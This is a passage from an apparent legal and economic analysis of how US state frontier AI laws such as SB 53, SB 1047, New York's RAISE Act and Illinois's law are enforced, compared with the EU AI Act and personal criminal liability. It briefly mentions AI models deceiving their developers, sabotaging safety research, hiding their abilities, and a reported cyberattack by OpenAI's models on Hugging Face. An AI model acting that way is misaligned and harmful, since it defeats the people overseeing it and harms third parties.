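Illinois restored the audit requirement, starting in 2028. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, examine the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance, and explain each deviation from the law. The developer must send the audit report to the attorney general and a state emergency agency within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to commission the audit is also a violation.

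An audit of this kind raises two of the five chances, detection and success in court, because a report that lists deviations alerts the attorney general and serves as evidence. If it raised detection under the narrow law from 0.5 to 0.8 and success in court from 0.7 to 0.8, p would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. The state would gain less from raising the fine by half.

Whether real audits deter violations depends partly on who pays the auditor. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model a market in which private regulators inspect AI companies. Companies race to release a product, and those that skip safety work go faster unless a regulator catches them and slows them down. Each regulator first decides whether to spend money on good detection, and companies see that decision before they choose how safe to be, so good detection can deter them. But a regulator paid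 a flat fee saves money by detecting nothing.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model, because once companies behave safely there is nobody left to catch, the bounties stop, and regulators cut back on detection. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators except when they miss something they should have found.

An Illinois auditor is paid by the company it audits, an arrangement that resembles the flat fee in the model. But auditors have reputations to protect, and the Illinois law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so the result may not be as bad as the model predicts. Gallagher's objection is harder to answer, because if the framework requires little, even an honest and expert auditor will report that the company complied with it.

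Whistleblowers can reveal things that never appear in a document. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The July draft would have protected employees generally, as well as outside contractors. The Act therefore does not protect outside specialists whom a developer hires to attack its models in search of weaknesses, even though they may know more about the models' failures than most of the staff. An older provision of California's labour code protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a suspected breach of state law to a public body, but it does little for an employee who sees something dangerous that no law forbids.

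Illinois also protects covered employees and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gives investigators fresher evidence, but only for events that meet the law's definition of an incident.

### The Midas Project's complaint

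The first public allegation of a violation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first that OpenAI treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to sort models by danger. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

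The framework called for extra safeguards at that level against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If the claim is true, OpenAI violated SB 53 by departing from its own framework.

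OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the policy. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and an internal safety group agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxies.

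The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. According to Gallagher, two other outside commentators agreed.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the wording, although OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its interpretation in the safety report. The more general problem is that the same developer wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute with a short amendment.

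In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint. It has since acted against OpenAI over other events. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the subpoena on September 29. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced that he filed suit on November 15. The lawsuit's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex, but that may be only because his office does not discuss its inquiries.

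The lawsuit also suggests that the fourth step, winning the case, can be hard. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, even an attorney general who already knows about an incident can struggle to get the evidence to prove a violation.

In September the Midas Project broadened its accusation to at least three violations that year, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework for the purposes of the law. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 and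 GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says that this older policy has no assessment of loss of control.

This second complaint looks easier to prove because the state would not need to settle what "long-range autonomy" means. A missing tier does not show that OpenAI never assigned one internally, but SB 53 separately requires a developer to summarise its framework assessments when it releases a model.

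In both disputes, an outside group spotted the problem from documents OpenAI had published, and in the February dispute it did so within about a week. Detection is therefore not the weak step in enforcement when a breach shows up in public documents. Conduct inside the company is harder to detect. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, which outsiders have no easy way to check.

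### Time to cure a breach

Some AI laws, including Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, add a hurdle between opening a case and imposing a penalty. The Texas act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, and is not a frontier law. Before suing, the state attorney general must send the company written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed but didn't, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not have fixed.

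A company that cares only about money would ignore such a law until it received a notice. If a duty costs $500,000 to meet, and the chances for the first three steps are those of the narrow law, the company has an 18 percent chance of receiving a notice and an expected cost from waiting of about $88,000. It pays no fine even if the state catches it, so a higher maximum fine would not change this calculation.

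A cure period may be acceptable for a missing document, because the state wants the document. It makes much less sense for a safety test that should have come before a release. The developer can run the test later, but it keeps whatever it earned from releasing early, and the public has already borne the risk. California's lawmakers raised p, the chance that a violation is found and punished, at least for a first minor breach, when they dropped the July draft's grace period.

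### Whether the law will still be in force

Congress can override state laws, which is known as preemption. Several proposals would preempt state AI laws, but Congress has enacted none of them. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a House draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also override state laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in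 Senate* that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws by other means, though so far it has targeted different laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois remain law.

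Even a proposal that never passes can weaken deterrence, because a developer deciding today has to guess what the law will be when a court rules. If Congress has a one-in-ten chance each year of displacing a state's law, that law has an 81 percent chance of surviving a two-year case and a 66 percent chance of surviving a four-year one. This gives a defendant a reason to drag the case out. A temporary ban on enforcement could also outlast the state's deadline for suing over an old violation. But federal duties might come with stronger enforcement than the state laws they replaced, so a developer that counts on preemption could miscalculate.

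### Evidence on certainty and severity

Research on actual offenders has mostly found that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, but very little of that research concerns companies like OpenAI or Google.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on deterring individuals in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found far more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does, and noted that almost all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of arrest, not what happens afterwards. Of nine evaluations of "hot spots" policing, which sends extra patrols to places with a lot of crime, seven found significant reductions. Longer sentences had a real effect, but a modest one given the size of the threat. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third,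 and researchers found about 20 percent fewer arrests among them than in a comparison group.

Nagin's conclusion applies poorly to frontier developers. Many offenders have only a vague idea of the sentence for their crime, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue has lawyers who know the penalties. The prison terms in these studies were also already long, so extra years added little deterrence, whereas a $1 million maximum fine is tiny for a company with $13 billion in sales. This research is therefore not evidence that cutting such a fine did no harm.

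In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tested whether fining one American pulp or paper mill changed the behaviour of others in the same state. They used the reports that mills must regularly file on their own water pollution. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills concluded that it was serious about enforcement. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

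This study is probably the most useful of the three for frontier AI. All the large developers would hear about the first SB 53 fine within hours, and each would revise its estimate of p. If a developer raised its estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, its expected sanction would be five times as large, with no change in the law. But the mills had numerical discharge limits and reported their discharges, so regulators could see most violations without looking for them. Frontier developers report much less, and they wrote the standards they report against. A fine over a missing document might make every company publish its documents on time without changing hidden conduct much.

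The broadest evidence on corporate crime comes from *What Works?*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues that combined 58 studies. Punishment on its own had no reliable effect. Regular inspections looked more promising, especially alongside education or cooperation with the industry, and combinations of several measures had the clearest effect. Illinois's law comes closest of the three state laws to such a combination, with yearly audits, incident reports and fines, although a private auditor is a weaker check than a government inspector.

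The studies in the meta-analysis cover very different offences, though, and many come from industries with hundreds or thousands of firms. In an industry that large, a policy that persuades most companies to comply achieves most of its purpose. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so the average rate of compliance matters less than what the least careful developer does.

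## Court orders before harm has happened

If the least careful developer decides that a release is worth more than any penalty, the state can protect the public only by stopping the release. American courts usually do this with an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. A court issues a pre-harm injunction before any damage has occurred.

Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that a new model is dangerous, but releasing it would earn $200 million and the maximum fine is $1 million. Even a certain fine would not deter the company, because it would still come out $199 million ahead. If the state had a 90 percent chance of persuading a court to block the release before it began, the expected gain would drop to $20 million. That is still far more than the fine, so the company may well try anyway, but nine times out of ten the court would block the release and nobody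 outside the company would be exposed to the model.

An injunction can therefore prevent harm without deterring anyone. A fine adds to the right-hand side of Becker's inequality, whereas an injunction reduces the gain on the left. If q is the chance that a court blocks the violation before it pays off, the developer complies when

(1 − q) × G < p × (F + L)

Consider the case where a company stands to gain $200 million (G) from a violation, is sure to be fined $1 million, and faces no other losses. The company would give up the violation voluntarily only if the chance of a court order blocking that gain (q) exceeded 99.5 percent.

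In California, a person who disobeys a court order can be fined up to $1,000 and jailed for up to five days for each contempt. Someone who refuses to do what the order requires, while still able to do it, can be jailed for longer. The fine is trivial, but the threat of jail would deter most executives from launching a product in defiance of an order.

### SB 1047 from draft to final text

A court can stop a release only if the release would break a legal duty and the court has the power to issue an order. SB 1047 provided both. Its early drafts required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, certain kinds of damage worth at least $500 million, or something comparably grave. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out that this wording arguably required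 a developer only to try its best not to release the model. The committee's amendments replaced it with a flat prohibition.

The power to issue orders changed more. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had objected to the deletion of models as an excessively harsh penalty, although the draft allowed deletion only if there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Under the June version, an attorney general with reasonable cause to suspect a violation could ask a court for a temporary or permanent injunction, the deletion of the model and its weights, or a full shutdown. All of these orders required actual harm or an imminent risk. Fines did not, so the state could have fined a developer for careless testing that hurt nobody, but it could not have shut down the model unless harm was imminent.

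A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists orders to modify, shut down or delete a model among the court's powers. *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, says such orders were for "special cases".

The August amendments reversed the arrangement. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) requires harm or imminent risk for the main fine on developers, but not for injunctions, which it lists separately.

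| Version of SB 1047 | Fine when nobody has been harmed | Injunction when nobody has been harmed | Orders named in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Yes | Only if the risk was imminent | Deletion, full shutdown |
| July 2024 | Yes | In "special cases" | Modification, full shutdown, deletion |
| August 2024, as passed | Only if the risk was imminent | Yes, under ordinary California law | None |

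The amended SB 1047 gave up most of its power to punish developers before harm occurred, but it still let the attorney general seek injunctions. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists injunctions separately from fines, and the commentator thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, concluded that an injunction was the only remedy for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says that after the change the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That is wrong for injunctions and too narrow even for fines, which were available for a violation that caused any bodily injury or property damage.

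The ban that a court could enforce also became wider in one respect. Foley & Lardner noted that the July version covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use. The final version covered any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, so a company that used an unreasonably dangerous model for its own research would have broken the ban even if it had no customers.

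The bill's sponsors played down the remaining power to seek court orders before harm. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar it calls "high but reachable when truly necessary". It also notes that the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies. A court could probably still have ordered either, because the final text allowed any other relief the court considered appropriate.

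An injunction may have been easier to get than the sponsors suggested. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court held that when a public body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that specifically provides for one, and will probably win its case, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the two harms. SB 1047 specifically provided for injunctions, so the state could have relied on that presumption. A developer facing months of delay would presumably have tried to rebut it.

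The attorney general would also have needed to learn of the danger in time. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol before training and to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Employees could have reported an unreasonably dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. But the most useful document for a new model, the developer's statement assessing the harms it might cause, would not have been due until 30 days after release, which might have been too late for a court order to prevent the harm.

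### What the enacted laws allow

SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. The Act's whistleblower rules let an employee seek an injunction against retaliation, but the Act gives the attorney general no express power to seek an order halting a release. It also does not ban the release of dangerous models, so even a judge willing to issue an order under SB 53 could do little more than require a developer to publish a missing document or run a promised test.

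New York came closer to allowing court orders before harm. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. It let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as a fine. Together, these provisions would have let the state go to court before a release, but the March 2026 amendments deleted the ban.

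Like SB 53, the final RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 rely on civil penalties, and neither bans the release of a dangerous model. If a developer fully followed a weak framework, a court would have no violation to stop, even if the model were dangerous.

The loss of New York's ban arguably matters more than the cut in its fines. California is trying to fill the same gap by seeking an injunction against OpenAI under general state law. Newsom's November proposals would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency.

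### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Brookings attributes the August amendment to SB 1047's enforcement provisions to a request from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated. In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers replaced most "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. The term referred mainly to the power to sue companies for large penalties over the content of their safety plans when no harm had occurred.

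1. Companies do not have adequate incentives of their own to manage catastrophic risk, so the law should supply some.
2. AI safety is an immature science in which researchers are still working out the best practices.
3. Detailed rules written now will therefore often be wrong, and may lock the industry into poor methods.
4. State agencies are badly placed to write those rules, because they have never built a frontier model and their mandate would be broad and vague.
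5. Developers understand their models best and can improve their safeguards as they learn.
6. A developer that expects to be liable for a catastrophe has good reason to choose safeguards that work.

Anthropic concluded that the state should make each developer publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but let the developer decide what the plan contains. Companies that doubted the risks could ignore them, but if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the developer's plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

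In the letter, Anthropic supported the second premise with its own experience. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic also pointed out that a training run can last several months, which makes it impractical to list every test in advance. Lawmakers accepted this last point and changed the deadline for recording specific tests from before training to before release.

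Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act before harm occurred if a company failed to write, publish or carry out a plan or made materially false statements about it, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Anthropic also wanted to replace deletion with "full securing", under which a developer would destroy every copy of a model's weights except a minimal number in highly secure storage. It argued that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create.

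The second to fifth premises make a good case against a state agency that dictates safety methods, which SB 1047's planned regulator might have become, but a much weaker case against injunctions. A judge deciding whether to block one release looks at one model and the evidence about it, and doesn't have to write a testing standard for the whole industry. But the judge would have to decide what counts as an "unreasonable" risk, probably with less technical help than an agency would have. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the remaining power to seek injunctions "still a vector for overreach". It also judged that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, so it evidently did not regard that power as disqualifying.

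The August letter estimated that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might start to make sense in as little as two or three. If both estimates were right, dangerous models could arrive before anyone had settled how to handle them, leaving developers to choose their own safeguards when the choice mattered most.

The June 2024 committee analysis quotes a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for concrete harm. A year later, in its work on SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted a more balanced passage from the International AI Safety Report. The report says that early measures based on thin evidence might prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could make it impossible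 to reduce the risk.

When the possible harm is very large, blocking a release can be worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. Suppose that a three-month block costs the developer and its customers $1 billion, that the model has some chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that the delay is long enough to remove the danger. The block is worth the cost if that chance is above 0.1 percent. A court would hardly call a one-in-a-thousand risk "imminent", and a judge might hesitate even at one in a hundred, where the expected harm is $10 billion. A law that allows early action only against imminent threats will therefore prevent it in many of the cases where it would be worth the cost. However, the calculation depends heavily on the probability of harm, which nobody can measure well. A state that blocked releases on every one-in-a-thousand guess would do real harm, including to people who would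 have used the models for medicine or for defence against cyberattacks.

### Regulation before harm and liability after it

The rest of Anthropic's proposal depends on its sixth premise, that liability gives developers a good enough reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell examined this premise in general terms in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared two ways of controlling risk, making people pay for harm after it occurs and setting safety requirements that apply whether or not harm occurs. The better choice depends on four factors.

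| Consideration | When it favours liability | When it favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company knows more about the risk than the state | The state knows as much or more |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find and sue the company | The company might escape suit |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare and supervision is expensive | Supervision is cheap compared with the risk |

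Anthropic's argument is mostly about knowledge, and it is strong on that point. A developer will usually understand its own model better than a state official does, though audits and incident reports could narrow the gap.

The next two considerations point the other way for a catastrophe. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model it was, or whether the attacker needed one. SB 1047 was meant to reduce this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care that their models' actions, and the resulting critical harms, could be traced back to the models. Administrative cost is less clear-cut. Liability costs little to administer while nothing goes wrong, but supervision would not be very expensive either, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to watch.

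Shavell's paper argues for using both methods, in a mix that depends on how these considerations balance. On that view, Anthropic's plan divides the work between them about right for harms that a developer can pay for, but it leaves too little to the state when the harm is more than the developer can pay.

### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analyzed what happens when a party cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof because no one can collect the full amount a court orders it to pay. A company that can lose only what it owns has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

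Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its model could cause $1 trillion in harm. If the worst happens, the company loses $100 billion and other people bear the remaining $900 billion, so the company has no financial reason to take that 90 percent of the harm into account. It would have a financial reason to take all the harm from a $50 billion disaster into account, because it could pay in full.

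Suppose, using invented figures, that better safeguards would cost $300 million and would lower the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society, far more than the safeguards cost. Their value to the company depends on the liability rule.

| Who is deciding, and under what rule | Value of the safeguards | Worth $300 million? |
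|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | Yes |
| Company that pays for any harm, careful or not | $100 million | No |
| Company that pays only if careless, and courts always recognise carelessness | $500 million | Yes |
| Company that pays only if careless, and courts recognise it half the time | $250 million | No |

Under the first of the three liability rules, the safeguards reduce the company's expected loss by only $100 million (0.1 percent of $100 billion). Under a fault-based rule, a careful company owes nothing, so installing the safeguards removes the whole 0.5 percent chance of losing everything. Shavell likewise found that limited assets do less to weaken the incentive to take care under a fault-based rule than under one that makes a company pay regardless of fault.

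This helps Anthropic's argument, since both its proposal and SB 1047 depended on whether developers took reasonable care. But the benefit disappears in the last row, where courts often fail to recognise carelessness. That is a realistic worry in an immature field, because a court will struggle to say that a developer fell short if experts still disagree about what good safeguards look like. The second premise of Anthropic's argument therefore weakens the sixth.

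Limited assets also affect the fines in the enacted laws. If A stands for everything the company owns, the expected sanction is no longer p × (F + L) but

p × min(F + L, A)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. When claims for damages already exceed A, a fine adds nothing to what the company loses. In a trillion-dollar catastrophe it would make no difference to this developer whether California's ceiling was $1 million, $10 million or $10 billion. Larger fines can still deter the earlier violations that make a catastrophe more likely, such as skipping a test, provided that the state catches them in time.

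An insurer could pay what the company can't, but Shavell showed that a judgment-proof company has too little reason to buy full cover, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A law could make insurance compulsory, and Anthropic mentioned regulating insurance in its August letter as one way to strengthen incentives, but insurers probably wouldn't cover $1 trillion at any price. SB 1047 dealt with a smaller version of the problem by telling courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying.

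Shavell's model leaves out the ordinary human reasons people who run AI companies have for not wanting to kill anyone. Those reasons may well matter more than liability. But neither they nor liability do much to restrain a developer that sincerely and mistakenly believes its model is safe. An injunction could stop that developer if the state had better evidence or more cautious judgment.

### The European power to restrict or recall a model

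The EU AI Act kept the kind of power the American laws lack. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restricting or withdrawing a model limits its further supply, while a recall is meant to take it out of use. The Commission may act when this is "necessary and appropriate", even if no one has been hurt. It doesn't need a judge's approval first, but the provider can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

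The procedure gives the provider several chances to avoid the harshest measures. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a suspected risk. The Commission can then demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through its interface or even its source code. Before the Commission requires a measure, its AI Office may open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable safeguards at this stage, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

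This design meets some of Anthropic's concerns, because the provider can propose its own safeguards and the Commission can examine a particular model instead of relying on a general rule. The Act ties an order to reduce systemic risk to a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation. It sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic, so the provider has to rely on the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

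The Commission is also likely to have more warning than an American attorney general. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. SB 53 lets a developer wait until release day to publish its report on a new model.

The European power also has limits. A provider that refuses to comply faces the Act's usual turnover-based fine. If keeping the model on sale were worth more than that, one fine might not make it comply, although continued refusal would probably lead to another. An order covers only the EU market. If a company has published a model's weights, a recall can stop the company from distributing them further but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

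## Criminal penalties and personal liability

The fines and orders in these laws apply to companies. Under early drafts of SB 1047, one executive at each developer could also have gone to prison for lying to the state about whether the company had obeyed the law. Lawmakers removed that provision in August 2024, and none of the three state laws enacted since includes it.

### What SB 1047 would have made a crime

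An early version of the California bill required each developer of a covered model to certify its compliance to the planned regulator every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury means willfully stating as true something important that one knows to be false, and it carries two to four years in prison.

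SB 1047 treated releasing an unreasonably dangerous model as a civil matter, though many people believed that the bill would jail developers whose models turned out to be unsafe. An officer would have committed a crime by certifying that the company had run its required tests while knowing that it had skipped them. Honestly certifying compliance would not have been a crime, even if the model later contributed to deaths. Brookings lists the claim that any mistake in a developer's safety paperwork could lead to jail among the misrepresentations of the bill.

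The critics had a small point, because section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. Courts still require willfulness, so an honest belief is a defence, but an officer who signed without checking anything would have had some reason to worry.

In the press release announcing the August amendments, Senator Wiener's office repeated that opponents had misrepresented the provision and argued that a civil penalty is enough to deter lying to the government. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties would now apply to false statements to authorities.

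That argument is hard to reconcile with the August limits on the main fine. Under those limits, a developer that lied in its paperwork but endangered nobody would not have owed the fine.

A developer that knowingly lied in its compliance filing might still have committed a crime under the amended SB 1047. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the renamed "statements of compliance" would go to the attorney general and fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. The overview names no statute, but the most likely one is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged "instrument" for filing in a public office. The usual maximum sentence is three years. If a court had counted a statement of compliance as an instrument, the amendment would have cut the maximum sentence for a knowing lie from four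 years to three. The amendment therefore probably weakened the bill less than either side implied, although an executive is more likely to notice a penalty stated on the form they sign than one in an old section of the Penal Code.

### Why a threat to one person works differently

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost. The executive who chose to break the rule may own only a little of the company and may earn a bonus from the violation. For that executive, the comparison is

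b < p × s × (F + L) + c × J

where b is everything the executive personally gains from the violation, s is the share of the company that he or she owns, c is the chance of a criminal conviction, and J is the sentence in money terms, as in Becker's model. The executive obeys if the inequality holds.

Suppose an executive owns 1 percent of a developer and will gain $500,000 if a model ships on time, but meeting the deadline requires skipping a promised test. Let p be 0.1 and L be zero. A $1 million fine on the company then costs the executive an expected $1,000, and a $10 million fine costs $10,000. The fine would have to reach $500 million to cancel out the executive's gain. But if the executive would pay $20 million to stay out of prison, a 2.5 percent chance of conviction would cancel it out regardless of the fine.

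(The example leaves out the possibility that the company fires the executive, which is often the more realistic threat.)

In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), Polinsky and Shavell argued that the state may need to punish employees even when their company must pay for the harm they cause. That liability gives the company a reason to discipline employees itself, but its discipline may be too weak. The worst it can usually do is dismiss someone, and the harm may be far larger than anything that person loses with the job. The state can add a fine or, if the employee can't pay a large enough fine, a prison term.

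Their argument assumes that the company faces the full cost of the harm. A developer that can owe at most $1 million for a violation has much less reason to discipline anyone, and if the violation was profitable, it may prefer to promote the person responsible. This strengthens the case for personal sanctions, mainly prison, because a company that wants the violation can find ways to make up an employee's fine through pay but cannot serve the employee's prison sentence.

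The gap between company and executive is narrower at some AI developers than in the example. A founder who owns a fifth of a company effectively bears a fifth of any fine. But $200,000 of a $1 million fine is a small sum to such a founder, while a prison sentence would be a serious penalty.

### Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley

The closest American precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its periodic financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

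Executives' behaviour changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared American companies before and after the Act in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Managers can raise their reported profits through accounting judgments, such as a low estimate of how many customers won't pay, or through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The use of accounting judgments for this purpose grew steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, while the use of real decisions, which had been declining, rose.

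Executives apparently replaced conduct that could make a certificate false with conduct that could not, even though the new conduct may cost shareholders more. An AI executive who had to certify that the company followed its framework could similarly reduce the risk of a false certificate by promising less in the framework.

How much of the change came from the certificates is hard to tell, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the scandals alone would have made many managers more careful. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem better isolated the effect of certification in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007). In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, ordered the heads of 947 large firms to swear to their recent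 accounts by a deadline. Investors reacted no differently to the firms that certified on time than to those that did not. Beverly Hirtle, however, found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge. Hirtle's result may be the better guide for frontier developers, which are at least as opaque as banks. However, share prices measure what investors learned, so neither result shows whether certification reduced lying.

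Prosecutors have rarely used the criminal provision. The first chief executive they charged under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and some testified against Scrushy, but the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. One of the five, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges and was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

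Five cooperating insiders could not convince a jury that the chief executive knew about false accounts, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that an AI executive knew a statement about safety testing was false. The AI case would be harder because accounting has settled rules, while the truth of "We complied with our framework" can depend on what the framework means, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project showed.

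The certificates may have worked anyway, because c did not have to be large. It had to be 2.5 percent in the example above, and an executive who has watched Scrushy's trial may count the trial itself as part of the punishment. Many chief executives also responded to the Act by making their subordinates sign certificates of their own, which sent questions to the people who knew the answers and made it harder for anyone to plead ignorance later.

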